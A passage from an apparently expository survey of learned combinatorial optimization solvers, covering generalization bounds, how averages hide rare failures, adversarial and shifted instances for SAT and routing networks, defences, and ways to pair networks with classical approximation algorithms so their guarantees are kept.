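The average gap is the expected difference between the solver's cost and the optimum, with both divided by an estimate of the instance's optimal cost. If that estimate is exact, the gap measures how far the mean ratio is from 1. Here d is the number of weights, M limits their size, and a is the gap that the approximation algorithm guarantees (½ in the example). The theorem adds random noise of strength σ to the weights because the cost would otherwise jump as they change. P measures how quickly the noise spoils the algorithm's guarantee. With the best choice of σ, the error beyond the guaranteed gap a shrinks roughly like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many instances.

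The assumptions are demanding. The training instances must be independent samples from the distribution the solver will be used on, and the learned part must be linear with bounded features. The approximation algorithm's guarantee must degrade only gradually under noise, and Parmentier proves that it does for the spanning tree problem. Training must find the exact minimum of the noisy loss, but Parmentier uses heuristic search and leaves an exact method to future work. The bound applies to a solver that keeps adding noise to its weights when in use.

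Even if all these assumptions held, the bound would be too loose to guarantee anything at the scale of the experiments. The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but in the spanning tree experiment, with 600 training instances and σ = 0.001, the bound's first term alone exceeds 1,700, even for a single weight confined to the range from −1 to 1. Getting that term down to 0.1 would take about 180 billion instances. The evidence that the solver performs well comes instead from the experiments, where its solutions were on average 2.7 percent away from a bound on the optimum on validation instances, and it clearly beat the approximation algorithm in tests.

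Aubin-Frankowski, De Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bounds of Surrogate Policies for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, address the assumption of exact training with a bound that has separate terms for the noise, the limited sample and the failure to find the best weights. To control the last term, they analyse a global optimization method that exploits the smoothness of the noisy loss. In practice, they recommend stochastic gradient descent, which that analysis doesn't cover. Their result is again a bound on the average, measured against the best solver in the class. They say this solver may be far from optimal if the developer chose the class poorly.

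### OptGNN's learnability lemma

Yau and colleagues prove a similar lemma for OptGNN, which they call "PAC-learnable" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They show that with on the order of Φ⁶/ε⁴ training instances of size Φ, the weights with the lowest average training loss have, with high probability, an expected loss within ε of that average.

This loss measures how good the vectors are for the relaxation, before rounding. For Max-Cut, rounding preserves an average guarantee because the factor of 0.878 for random hyperplanes holds for any unit vectors. Some weights of a deep enough OptGNN come close to the relaxed optimum, so with the weights that have the lowest training loss, the network would cut a fraction of the edges that, averaged over D, is nearly 0.878 times the fraction cut by the best cuts. On a particular graph, the vectors could still have an objective near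 zero.

The lemma also assumes that training finds the best weights, and Yau and colleagues concede that their analysis is "insufficient to explain the empirical success of backprop", the usual method of computing gradients for training. The numbers are again impractically large. For the largest Barabási–Albert graphs in their experiments, Φ is about 8,000, so Φ⁶/ε⁴ is about 3 × 10²⁷ for ε = 0.1.

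Even this count seems too low. The proof covers the space of weights with a fine grid, and the number of samples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of grid points. The published figure counts only the weights, but the grid must become exponentially finer as layers are added, which multiplies the number of samples needed by at least the number of layers. The corrected count is still polynomial in Φ, so the qualitative conclusion holds. A 16-layer network like those in the experiments has far fewer weights and needs fewer samples, but the representation theorem doesn't cover a network that shallow.

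### How an average hides rare failures

Suppose a solver has a ratio of 1.02 on 99 percent of instances and 10 on the remaining 1 percent. Its mean ratio is

0.99 × 1.02 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 1.11

A low mean ratio limits how often such failures occur, but does not rule them out. Since no ratio is below 1, the share of instances with a ratio of t or more is at most (mean − 1)/(t − 1). With a mean of 1.11, at most 1.2 percent of instances can have a ratio of 10 or more, but up to 11 percent can have a ratio of at least 2. If the mean is only guaranteed to be at most 2, 11 percent of instances could have a ratio of 10.

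Training a heuristic to do better on average can make its worst result worse. Parmentier trained a heuristic that orders jobs on one machine, where each job has an earliest start time and the goal is to minimize the sum of the finishing times. Over 2,400 test instances, a version trained to imitate optimal schedules produced sums that were on average 1.81 percent above the best found by any tested method, and at worst 8.57 percent above it. Training directly on the sum of the finishing times reduced the average excess to 0.63 percent but raised the worst to 24.53 percent. After a local search improved the schedules, the directly trained version did better on both measures, with an average excess of 0.34 percent and a worst of 4.59 percent, compared with 1.10 and 6.88 percent for the version trained by imitation.

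### How much a clean test record proves

Testing can bound a solver's failure rate without any theory of how the solver works. Suppose failure is defined as, for example, a ratio above 2, and let p be the share of instances from D on which the solver fails. The chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. So if no test fails, we can say with 95 percent confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

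He and Vitercik's test sets for PDNAR each contain 100 graphs. If a solver passes 100 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 percent. A solver that fails on 1 percent of instances has a 37 percent chance of passing all 100. Showing with the same confidence that a solver fails less than once in a million instances would take about three million tests without a failure.

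The same calculation applies to the worst result in a test. The largest excess among the 2,400 instances in Parmentier's scheduling test was 24.53 percent. One can be 95 percent confident that, in an even mix of similar instances, at most about 0.125 percent would have a larger excess. But the test gives no upper limit on the excess for those instances.

These limits hold only for the distribution the test instances were drawn from. If the bad instances in the earlier example made up 10 percent of those seen in use, instead of 1 percent, the same solver's mean ratio would rise from 1.11 to 1.92.

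### Why labelled instances tend to be easy

Developers who train on optimal solutions can use only small instances, such as PDNAR's graphs of 16 vertices. In a vehicle scheduling problem that Parmentier studied, earlier training by imitation used instances with 50 tasks because exact solvers could not handle larger ones, though the test instances had up to 5,000. Training directly on solution cost allowed instances with up to 1,000 tasks and lowered the average excess over the best known solutions to 0.25 percent, from 1.01 percent for the best version trained by imitation. When both methods used only the small instances, imitation did better.

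A developer could instead generate instances together with their answers, for example by building a graph around a known solution. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proved a limit on this approach for yes-or-no problems, such as whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices. The cover itself is a short proof of a "yes". But if NP ≠ coNP, a standard conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, then for some graphs a "no" has no proof of polynomial length.

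Suppose a polynomial-time generator uses coin tosses to output graphs with correct answers. Anyone with a record of the tosses can rerun the generator and check that it produces the same graph and answer. Since the generator never gives a wrong answer, the record is a short proof of the answer. The generator therefore cannot output a graph whose answer is "no" if that answer has no short proof. Yehuda and colleagues conclude that every efficient generator of labelled instances for an NP-hard problem leaves out some instances, and that the instances it does produce form an easier problem, which is not NP-hard.

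Easier instances can still be hard. The RB graphs on which Yau and colleagues tested OptGNN, for example, are hard to solve even though they contain hidden optimal solutions. At the other extreme, Yehuda and colleagues construct an artificial NP-hard problem in which the first bit of a long input almost always reveals the answer when the input comes from any efficient generator.

They also show how this bias can make test results misleading. They trained networks to decide whether the results of one database query always contain those of another, an NP-complete problem. A theorem prover labelled a small set of query pairs, and the researchers made 99 variants of each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer. After 15 million training examples, the networks were right on 94.2 percent of new pairs generated in the same way. Accuracy fell on the complete set of 537 million pairs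 in which each query had two conditions, even though always answering "no" would have been right more than 90 percent of the time. It fell further on pairs of longer queries.

The theorem doesn't apply to solvers trained without labels, such as OptGNN and the facility location network of Qian and colleagues, because anyone can quickly generate unlabelled graphs of every kind. But measuring a solver's exact ratio requires the optimum, so the same limit applies to any test set whose optimal values come from a fast generator. For large instances without known optima, developers can compare the solver with other solvers or with a dual bound.

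## How learned solvers fail on shifted and adversarial instances

If a solver passes every test, we can bound how often it is likely to fail on instances from the same source as the tests, but not on other instances. Researchers therefore also test solvers on instances from a different source (a distribution shift) or search for an instance on which a particular solver does badly (an adversarial instance). One adversarial search found travelling salesman instances with 200 cities on which a network's tours were on average 63 percent longer than the optimum, compared with 0.7 percent on ordinary instances. Classical solvers also do worse on some instances, so a fair comparison has to include a search for those too.

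### Keeping track of the optimum

Suppose a solver returns a vertex cover of weight 12 on a graph whose best cover weighs 10, a ratio of 1.2. Someone adds an edge, and the solver now returns a cover of weight 13. If the best cover still weighs 10, the ratio rises to 1.3. But if the best cover now weighs 11, the ratio falls to about 1.18, so the solver has done slightly better. An attack that only tries to increase the weight of the solver's cover may therefore just find graphs whose best covers are heavy.

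Solving every edited instance exactly would avoid this but is too slow for an attack that tries thousands of edits. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) instead used edits they call "sound", for which the new answer follows from the old one.

One target was NeuroSAT, a graph neural network that predicts whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Its yes-or-no output has no approximation ratio, but the attack on it shows clearly how sound edits work. A literal is a variable or its negation. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the attack may add or remove literals as long as each clause keeps one that the assignment makes true, so the same assignment satisfies the new formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the attack may remove literals or add clauses, since neither change can make it satisfiable.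 To choose among the permitted edits, the attack represents the presence of each literal in a clause as a number between 0 and 1, follows the gradient that increases the network's error, and converts the result back into a formula.

The attacked formulas came from the same random source as NeuroSAT's training data. With 5 percent of the literals changed, the network recognized fewer than 20 percent of the satisfiable formulas, and changing 0.2 percent was enough to bring that share below half. Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, and removing literals made the network misclassify about 30 percent of them. Geisler and colleagues' claim that they can fool NeuroSAT on the "overwhelming majority" of instances therefore fits only the satisfiable ones. Over an even mix of both kinds with 10 to 40 variables, the attacks lowered accuracy from 89 percent to 50 percent, which is no better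 than guessing, while random edits lowered it only to 86 percent.

Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time network like NeuroSAT must get some formulas wrong, but the attack shows that many of those formulas are only a few edits away from the training data.

For the travelling salesman problem, the sound edit adds a city Z. Inserting Z between cities A and B lengthens a tour by

detour(A, B) = d(A, Z) + d(Z, B) − d(A, B)

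Let P and Q be neighbours on the optimal tour. If detour(P, Q) is smaller than the detour for every other pair of cities, the new optimal tour is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. This is because removing Z from any tour of the enlarged set and joining its two neighbours gives a tour of the old cities, which is at least as long as the old optimum. Removing Z saves at least detour(P, Q), so no tour of the enlarged set is shorter than the old optimal tour with Z inserted between P and Q.

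Geisler and colleagues added five adversarially chosen cities to each instance. One network, DTSP, predicts whether a tour within a given length exists. In most cases where such a tour existed, the attack made DTSP predict that it did not. Another network, ConvTSP, constructs a tour. On instances that originally had 20 cities, the attack made its tours just over 2 percent longer than the optimum. A network can be wrong about many edges of the best tour and still return a good one. The loss is small, since a simple classical rule produces tours 2.3 percent longer than the optimum on ordinary instances.

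Geisler and colleagues did not attack any classical solvers. An exact SAT solver would answer every edited formula correctly given enough time, but some instances make exact solvers very slow. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (*Hard Instances on Demand*, 2026) searched for such instances and found a scheduling problem with ten jobs and five machines that took a commercial exact solver 238.6 seconds. The hardest of 100,000 random instances took 4.5 seconds.

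### Edits that cannot make the optimum worse

Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, developed a method called ROCO that doesn't need to know the optimum at all. It allows only edits that leave the optimum unchanged or improve it. If such an edit turns a minimization instance I into I′ and the solver's cost rises, then

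ALG(I′)/OPT(I′) ≥ ALG(I′)/OPT(I) > ALG(I)/OPT(I)

so the ratio must have risen. The loss is entirely due to the solver, because its earlier solution is still valid and costs no more than before.

The permitted edits depend on the problem. For the travelling salesman problem with one-way distances, ROCO halves the distance from one city to another. For job scheduling, it removes a requirement that one job wait for another. ROCO needs only the solver's output, so it can attack classical solvers the same way it attacks learned ones. Lu and colleagues tried several ways to choose edits, including random search, simulated annealing and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

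The table shows how much the trained attacker lengthened the average tour by making up to 20 edits to each instance. MatNet is a neural network, and LKH3 is a leading classical local search. The other two solvers are simple classical rules that build a tour one city at a time.

| Solver | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 12.9% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Furthest insertion | 8.6% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
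| MatNet | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| LKH3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The classical solvers degraded too. MatNet degraded more than LKH3 but much less than the simple rules, so being learned did not by itself make a solver fragile. The edits may also have shortened the optimal tours, so these figures may understate how much the approximation ratios rose.

Lu and colleagues also attacked solvers for maximum coverage. The task is to choose k sets that cover elements of the greatest total weight, and the attack adds elements to sets. A greedy rule, which repeatedly picks the set that adds the most uncovered weight, has a proven ratio of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. On the smallest instances, its solutions lost 1.5 percent of their value. The losses for three general-purpose solvers, each limited to half a second, were 1.1 percent for Gurobi, 4.6 percent for SCIP and 30 percent for CBC. On a version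 of the problem with an additional constraint, Gurobi's loss was 24 percent with a one-second limit. Lu and colleagues did not test a learned solver on either problem.

A worst-case guarantee limits such losses but doesn't prevent them. On a star with two leaves, where every vertex has weight 1, the primal–dual vertex cover algorithm that raises all dual variables together returns only the centre, which is optimal. If someone deletes one of the two edges, the algorithm returns both ends of the other. The cover's weight doubles to 2 while the optimum stays at 1, and no further edits can make the ratio exceed 2. Scheduling rules behave similarly. Removing waiting requirements made the schedules of one classical heuristic 15 percent longer on instances with 100 jobs. Graham's 1966 paper studied this kind of anomaly and proved a limit on its size for a simple scheduling rule.

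### Attacks that move the cities

A third approach compares the attacked solver with another solver. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Solve Travelling Salesman Problem with Hardness-Adaptive Curriculum*, generate hard instances by moving the cities along a gradient. As *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) explains, the gradient increases the hardness of an instance X for a model M, defined as

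hardness(X) = (cost of M's tour − cost of M′'s tour) / cost of M′'s tour

where M′ is a second model. Since the tour from M′ is never shorter than the optimum, this measure can underestimate how far M is from optimal but never overestimate it.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, used an attack of this type on POMO, a widely used network that is trained by reinforcement learning and builds a tour city by city. They report the optimality gap, which is the ratio minus 1 as a percentage. On 1,000 random instances with 100 cities, the attack raised POMO's mean gap from 0.14 to 35.8 percent. With 200 cities, the gap rose from 0.74 to 63.5 percent. The attack can move cities anywhere in the square, so the new instances may look quite different from the originals.

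The cities lie in a plane, so the triangle inequality holds and Christofides's algorithm would return a tour at most 1.5 times the optimum on each of these instances. POMO's mean ratio with 200 cities was 1.63, so its ratio exceeded 1.5 on some instances. POMO does not imitate Christofides's algorithm and has no worst-case guarantee of its own, but a user who replaced the algorithm with POMO would lose the 1.5 guarantee.

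LKH3's mean gap on the same instances was at most 0.005 percent, so the instances are not hard in general. But the attack targeted POMO, so this result doesn't show how LKH3 would fare against an attack designed for it. The ROCO experiments are a fairer comparison because they attacked each solver separately, and the difference in those experiments was much smaller.

For vehicle routing, where vehicles with limited capacity deliver to customers from a depot, POMO's mean gap rose from 1.2 to 4.0 percent with 100 customers and from 2.1 to 16.2 percent with 200.

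*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Multiple Objectives* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends these attacks to problems with conflicting objectives, such as finding a tour that is both short and cheap. Solvers for these problems return a set of compromises, and a network typically finds each one by optimizing one weighting of the objectives. The attack edits the instance separately for each weighting. The paper scores a set of solutions by its hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible objective values the solutions improve on.

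The attack lowered the hypervolume for classical solvers as well as for networks, so part of the drop comes from the instances themselves. Only the gap between the two kinds of solver measures how much worse the networks did. The largest gap was 7.09 percent, for a network called PMOCO on knapsack problems with 100 items. Drawing the data from log-normal, beta or gamma distributions instead of a uniform distribution generally had little effect, and the gaps were often smaller than on ordinary instances. Clustered cities were harder, and the gap widened as the clusters spread further apart.

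### What defences recover

Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each step, developers attack the current network and then train it on the resulting instances. With weights w, the aim is to minimize

average over training instances I of [ max over edits I′ of I of loss(w, I′) ]

The maximum loss would be a worst-case guarantee if it covered every possible instance, used the approximation ratio as the loss, and could be computed exactly. In practice, a few gradient steps find a bad instance near I, but not necessarily the worst one.

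Zhou and colleagues compared several defences for POMO. Simple adversarial training uses only attacked instances. The hardness-adaptive method of Zhang and colleagues mixes ordinary and attacked instances and gives more weight to the hard ones. Zhou and colleagues' own method, CNF, trains three copies of the network together, and another network decides which copies learn from which instances. All three copies then solve each test instance, and the user keeps the best tour. The table gives mean gaps, with a new attack on each defended network.

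| Training | Ordinary, 100 cities | Attacked, 100 cities | Ordinary, 200 cities | Attacked, 200 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, no defence | 0.14% | 35.8% | 0.74% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial, one network | 0.37% | 0.33% | 2.15% | 1.15% |
| Adversarial, three networks | 0.26% | 0.24% | 1.88% | 1.01% |
| Hardness-adaptive, three networks | 0.14% | 0.32% | 0.68% | 1.27% |
| CNF, three networks | 0.12% | 0.22% | 0.61% | 0.95% |

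Every defence removed nearly all of the loss caused by this attack. Simple adversarial training made the network worse on ordinary instances, and with 200 cities the network did better on attacked instances than on ordinary ones. It also did worse than undefended POMO on two other random layouts of 100 cities. The hardness-adaptive method and CNF avoided both problems, but they take three times as long when run sequentially.

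NeuroSAT recovered much less. After Geisler and colleagues trained it for another ten epochs with some edited formulas, its accuracy under attack rose from 50 to 54 percent on formulas with 10 to 40 variables and from 39 to 44 percent on formulas with 50 to 100. They suggest that the network isn't expressive enough. They argue that a sufficiently expressive network could in principle be both accurate and robust, because every edited formula has a definite correct answer. But if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time network can be right on every formula.

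Liu and colleagues added attacked instances to the training data and concentrated on the weightings where the network did worst. On clustered instances with 100 cities and two objectives, the gap between PMOCO and the classical baseline fell from 1.40 to 0.06 percent. On uniformly distributed instances with 200 cities, it fell only from 2.29 to 2.17 percent. These tests measure how well the defended networks generalize, but they don't repeat the attack.

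A good score against an attack doesn't bound the worst-case ratio, because

max over the instances tried of ALG(I)/OPT(I) ≤ max over all instances of ALG(I)/OPT(I)

Each attack gives a lower limit on the worst ratio, whereas a guarantee is an upper limit. A better search can only raise the lower limit, sometimes by a lot. When Lu and colleagues attacked CBC on the smallest coverage instances, random search reduced its value by 14 percent and the trained attacker reduced it by 30 percent. Retraining a network to defend it also changes its weights, so it may fail on instances that it solved well before.

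The reported gap for CNF uses the best of three tours, but each test instance came from an attack on only one of the three networks. An attack on all three together might produce a larger gap. The figures are also means, so individual instances may have much larger gaps.

### Changes in layout, demand and size

Solvers can also do badly on instances that were not chosen to make them fail. In *MixRoute*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 179 test sets of instances with 100 cities or customers, varying the layout, customer demands, vehicle capacity and delivery times. On the travelling salesman problem, POMO's mean gap was 0.88% for uniformly random cities, 2.99% for cities in stripes and 3.89% for cities in clusters. These increases are far smaller than those from the attack.

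The differences were larger for vehicle routing. On uniformly random customers, POMO's routes were on average 0.93 percent shorter than LKH3's. They were 7.1 percent longer when the customers lay in a ring, and 8.3 percent longer when either the customers lay in stripes or the vehicles' capacity changed.

Yi and colleagues traced part of this loss to the layers that rescale the network's internal numbers. Their version combines three ways of rescaling and still trains only on uniform data. It removed the loss on rings and reduced it to 1.1 percent for stripes and 3.4 percent for capacity. But it did worse than POMO when the width of the delivery windows changed, with a gap of 12.6 percent compared with POMO's 7.7 percent.

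Results on benchmark libraries, which include some instances from real applications, vary with the choice of instances. On a vehicle routing library, Yi and colleagues report a mean gap of 11.8 percent for POMO and 7.9 percent for their version of it. *Learning with Foresight* (2026) reports 26.4 percent for POMO in its own library tests, 6.8 percent for another network, LEHD, and 6.4 percent for LEHD with a new training method.

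An increase in instance size alone can make a learned solver perform worse. *Improving Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing with Locally Augmented Preferences and Representation Disentanglement* (2026) tests a network trained on instances with 100 customers. Its mean gap was 3.7 percent on library instances with at most 250 customers, 5.7 percent on medium ones and 8.2 percent on the largest. However, PDNAR kept its advantage over the primal–dual algorithm on vertex cover graphs 64 times larger than those in training.

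At much larger sizes, some solvers return no usable answer. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) tests published networks on 228 travelling salesman instances with up to 100,000 cities. It counts a run as a failure if the solver runs out of memory, takes more than ten hours or returns a tour more than twice as long as the best known. The network BQ had a mean gap to the best known tour of 5 percent below 1,000 cities and 19 percent between 1,000 and 10,000. It solved only 4 of the 50 largest instances, with a mean gap of 52 percent. That mean leaves out the 46 failures, so it makes BQ look better than it was. Choosing the next city from a reduced set of candidates helps. The network L2R does this and solved all 228 instances, with a mean gap of 8.5 percent on the largest.

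A network can also fail on instances that are too small. In its fastest mode, the SIL network solved 65 of 99 vehicle routing instances that had fewer than 1,000 customers, with a mean gap of 40 percent. It solved all six of the largest instances, with a mean gap of 11 percent.

Returning an invalid solution is a separate kind of failure, which a solver's design can often prevent. POMO chooses each next city only from those it has not yet visited, so it always returns a complete tour, though the tour may be long. In these studies, classical solvers had the clearest failures to find valid solutions. LKH3 found no valid solution for a considerable fraction of Yi and colleagues' instances with delivery windows. CBC found none in time for some of Lu and colleagues' edited coverage instances, even though any k sets would have been valid. Returning k arbitrary sets in those cases would guarantee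 a valid solution but not a good one.

### Whether such instances occur in practice

Zhou and colleagues concede in a footnote that there may be no real attacker trying to make a routing solver fail. If a user's instances arise independently of the solver and resemble the training data, adversarial instances may be too rare to come up. The results with random edits support this, since the edits barely affected NeuroSAT and on average shortened MatNet's tours.

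Geisler and colleagues reply that adversarial instances are valid problem instances. In image recognition, a large enough edit can turn a picture into meaningless noise, but changing a formula's literals or adding five cities to a map still produces a valid problem. This shows that such instances are possible, but not that they are common. The library tests are better evidence that failures matter in practice, because gaps of 5 to 25 percent appeared there without any attack.

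Instances may also depend on the solver. In an auction where a solver decides which bids win, a bidder who gains from a poor allocation has a reason to look for bids that produce one. They could use a black-box search like ROCO, which needs no access to the network's weights.

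## Ways to combine a learned solver with a classical one and keep the bound

A user can guard against a learned solver's rare failures by also running a classical solver and using the better solution, provided they have the whole instance before they must act on any part of it. The classical guarantee then holds whatever the network does. Other designs put the network inside the classical algorithm and let it make only choices that don't affect the proof. But if the network alters the algorithm's input, the guarantee can fail even though every solution is still valid.

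### Keeping the better of two solutions

Let A be a classical algorithm with a proven factor of α for a minimization problem, and let N be a network. The combined solver works as follows:

1. Run A and N on the instance I.
2. Check that N's solution is valid, and discard it if not. For vertex cover, this takes one pass over the edges.
3. Return the cheaper of the remaining solutions.

The proof is one line:

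value returned ≤ A(I) ≤ α·OPT(I)

For a maximization problem, the solver returns the solution with the larger value, and the inequalities reverse. If A is randomized and α bounds its expected cost, the bound still holds, because the combined solver does at least as well as A in every run.

The combination is also at least as good on average as either solver alone. In the earlier example, the network's covers averaged 0.957 times the weight of the algorithm's. Keeping the lighter cover replaces the one bad ratio, 2.937, with 1, and the mean falls to 0.938. The attack on POMO produced tours that averaged 1.63 times the optimum. Running Christofides's algorithm as well and taking the shorter tour would have kept every tour within 1.5 times the optimum.

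Running both solvers gives up the network's speed advantage. On vertex cover graphs with 600 vertices, He and Vitercik report that their network takes 0.03 seconds and the primal–dual algorithm takes 0.30. Running one after the other takes 0.33 seconds, a tenth more than the algorithm alone but 11 times as long as the network alone. Running them in parallel takes 0.30 seconds.

A better implementation might avoid most of this running time. The classical solver doesn't have to be the one the network imitates. Bar-Yehuda and Even's version, which raises one price at a time, has an approximation factor of exactly 2 and runs in linear time. A graph with 600 vertices has fewer than 180,000 edges, so a compiled program should need only a few milliseconds.

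Keeping the better of the two solutions is possible only if both solvers can finish before either solution is used. A dispatcher who must assign each order as it arrives cannot do this. The next section covers such decisions.

### Accepting only steps that help

Instead of building its own solution, a network can propose changes to a classical one. The solver accepts a change only if the result is valid and costs no more than before. If C₀ is the classical cover and C₁, C₂ and so on are the later ones, then

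w(C_T) ≤ … ≤ w(C₁) ≤ w(C₀) ≤ α·OPT

On the path a–b–c with weights 0.4, 1 and 0.9, the primal–dual algorithm returns {a, b}, with weight 1.4. If the network then proposes dropping a, the solver accepts because b still covers both edges, and the weight falls to 1. The solver would reject a proposal to drop b instead, because that would leave the edge bc uncovered. A search can pass through worse solutions and still keep the bound if it stores and returns the best solution so far.

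*Taming Treewidth DP with Modulators* (Li, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search that replaces its current candidate only with one that is at least as good. This rule alone gives no approximation ratio, because the search starts from a random candidate. Starting from a classical algorithm's solution would supply a ratio.

### Learning what the proof leaves open

The factor-2 proof for vertex cover needs fair prices and a cover made up of tight vertices, but it doesn't fix the order or the amounts in which the prices rise. A network can therefore choose these freely. One way to arrange this is:

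1. The network proposes a price increase q(e) > 0 for each remaining edge.
2. The solver multiplies all the proposals by the same number t, the largest for which the prices stay fair, and raises the prices by the results.
3. Every vertex that has become tight joins the cover and leaves the graph with its edges.
4. The solver repeats these steps until no edges remain.

The largest t is the smallest ratio of residual weight to the sum of proposals among vertices with remaining edges. The vertex with this ratio becomes tight, so there are at most as many rounds as vertices. At the end, the prices are fair and every vertex in the cover is tight, so the factor of 2 holds for any network weights, even untrained ones.

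The choice of prices can greatly affect the weight of the cover. On the path a–b–c, raising the price of bc first makes c tight and then b, which gives a cover of weight 1.9. Raising ab first gives the cover {a, b}, with weight 1.4. Raising both together, with proposals of 0.3 for ab and 0.7 for bc, makes only b tight and gives the optimal cover, with weight 1. A badly trained network might choose the first option, but its cover would still weigh less than twice the optimum.

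The restriction also rules out some improvements, since the ratio on a single edge between two vertices of equal weight is still 2 whatever the network outputs. A final pass that deletes superfluous vertices never makes the cover heavier, so the network could also choose the order of the deletions while keeping the bound.

He and Vitercik's network predicts an increase in each edge's dual variable and separately predicts which vertices join the cover. Using the predicted increases as the proposals and ignoring the predicted cover would guarantee a cover within a factor of 2 of the optimum. They did not try this. The network might lose some of its average advantage, because it could no longer leave a tight vertex out of the cover.

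Some proofs leave fewer choices to a network. The Steiner forest problem asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects given pairs of points. The standard proof of a factor of 2 relies on the algorithm raising all the active dual variables at the same rate, so letting a network choose those rates would require a new proof.

For the travelling salesman problem, one can build a tour by inserting cities one at a time, each where it lengthens the tour least. Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis proved in 1977 that if distances obey the triangle inequality, the tour is at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 times the optimum for n cities, whatever the order of insertion. A network can therefore choose the order and keep this bound. The bound is weak, at 8 times the optimum for 100 cities, but the order affects the length of typical tours. Mielke, Bauknecht and colleagues (2025) report in *Preference-Based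 Gradient Estimation for ML-Guided Approximate Combinatorial Optimization* that on random instances with 100 cities, tours averaged 9.6 percent longer than the optimum when cities were inserted in random order, and 7.6 percent longer when the farthest remaining city was always inserted next.

### Learned branching in an exact solver

Exact solvers also make choices that cannot affect the answer. To find a minimum vertex cover, branch and bound solves the relaxation and picks a vertex v, often one with a fractional value. It then creates two subproblems, one with v in the cover and one without it. Every cover belongs to one of the two, so no choice of v can lose the optimum. The solver discards a subproblem when its relaxed optimum is no lower than the weight of the best cover found so far.

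The choice of v affects how many subproblems the solver must examine. A classical rule called strong branching makes good choices by testing several candidates first, but it is slow. In 2019, Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a graph neural network to imitate this rule in less time. Even if the network's choices are poor, the final solution is optimal as long as the solver discards subproblems only on the basis of valid bounds. If a network also predicted which subproblems to discard, a wrong prediction could remove the optimum.

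Learned branching gives no useful guarantee on running time. With 100 vertices, the search could reach 2¹⁰⁰ subproblems, or about 10³⁰. If the user stops it early, they get the best cover found so far, which has no proven approximation factor unless the search started from a cover that had one. A user with a deadline should therefore start the solver from a classical algorithm's solution.

In He and Vitercik's tests, Gurobi took an average of 230.8 seconds to solve 600-vertex instances without a starting cover, 227.8 with the algorithm's cover and 209.5 with the network's. The network's 9 percent saving was the largest across the three graph sizes they tried, but it is close to the variation between seeds. Giving Gurobi the lighter of the two covers would combine the network's better average with the algorithm's guarantee.

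### When the network changes the input

Mielke and colleagues also combine a network with a classical algorithm, but their network changes the instance that the algorithm receives. It gives each edge e a score s(e), and they multiply the edge's weight by

m(e) = 1 − σ(s(e))

where σ converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. A high score makes an edge look cheap, so the algorithm is more likely to use it. They then run an unmodified approximation algorithm on the altered graph.

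In this design, a proven algorithm produces the final solution, which is valid because changing the weights doesn't change which sets of edges form a tour. But the algorithm's approximation factor now compares the solution's total altered weight with the lowest possible altered total, whereas the user cares about the total under the original weights.

Suppose the task is to split a path u–v–x into two parts by removing edges of the least total weight, where uv weighs 1 and vx weighs 100. The best solution removes uv. If the network multiplies the weight of uv by 0.9 and that of vx by 0.005, the altered weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so even an exact algorithm will remove vx. Its approximation ratio is 1 on the altered graph and 100 on the original.

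A limit on the multipliers would limit the damage. Suppose all of them lie between a and b, with a > 0. The solution's original cost is at most 1/a times its altered cost. That altered cost is at most α times the altered optimum, which is at most b times the original optimum. Hence

original cost ≤ α·(b/a)·OPT

With multipliers between 0.9 and 1, the factor would be at most 1.12·α. Mielke and colleagues set no such limit, so a can be arbitrarily close to zero. The argument also requires α to hold on the altered graph. It may not hold for the travelling salesman problem, because rescaled distances can violate the triangle inequality.

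Mielke and colleagues claim that the algorithm ensures valid solutions and that a suitably trained network can make it optimal, but not that the approximation factor carries over to the original graph. The optimality claim concerns a limit in which the multipliers approach 0 on the edges of an optimal solution and 1 elsewhere, so the altered optimum approaches 0. An algorithm with a finite factor must then return a solution whose altered cost also approaches 0, and only the optimal solution has such a cost. Like the representation theorems for PDNAR and OptGNN, this result describes ideal scores, not the scores that training finds.

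The theorem doesn't extend to insertion algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, although the paper states in a corollary that it does. The approximation factor of these algorithms depends on the triangle inequality. In a small counterexample, the optimal tour visits cities A, B, C, D, E and F in that order, with distance 1 between neighbours. The distances from A to D and from B to E are 1.1, and all other distances are 2. With ideal scores, the distances between neighbours on the tour become almost 0 and the others barely change.

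Suppose the algorithm has inserted A, B and D and now has to insert E. The right place is between D and A, where inserting E changes the altered length by 0 + 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. Placing E between B and D changes it by 1.1 + 0 − 2 = −0.9, so the algorithm puts E there. Later insertions never change the order of cities already on the tour, so the final tour cannot be optimal.

In the experiments, solution quality depended heavily on training. The table gives mean gaps to the optimum for random points in the plane. REINFORCE and I-MLE are existing methods for estimating gradients through a non-differentiable algorithm. The method of Mielke and colleagues compares several solutions for the same graph and raises the scores of edges that appear only in the better ones.

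| Solver | 20 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Random insertion, original distances | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Guided by a network trained with REINFORCE, best of 20 runs | 8.0% | 52.8% |
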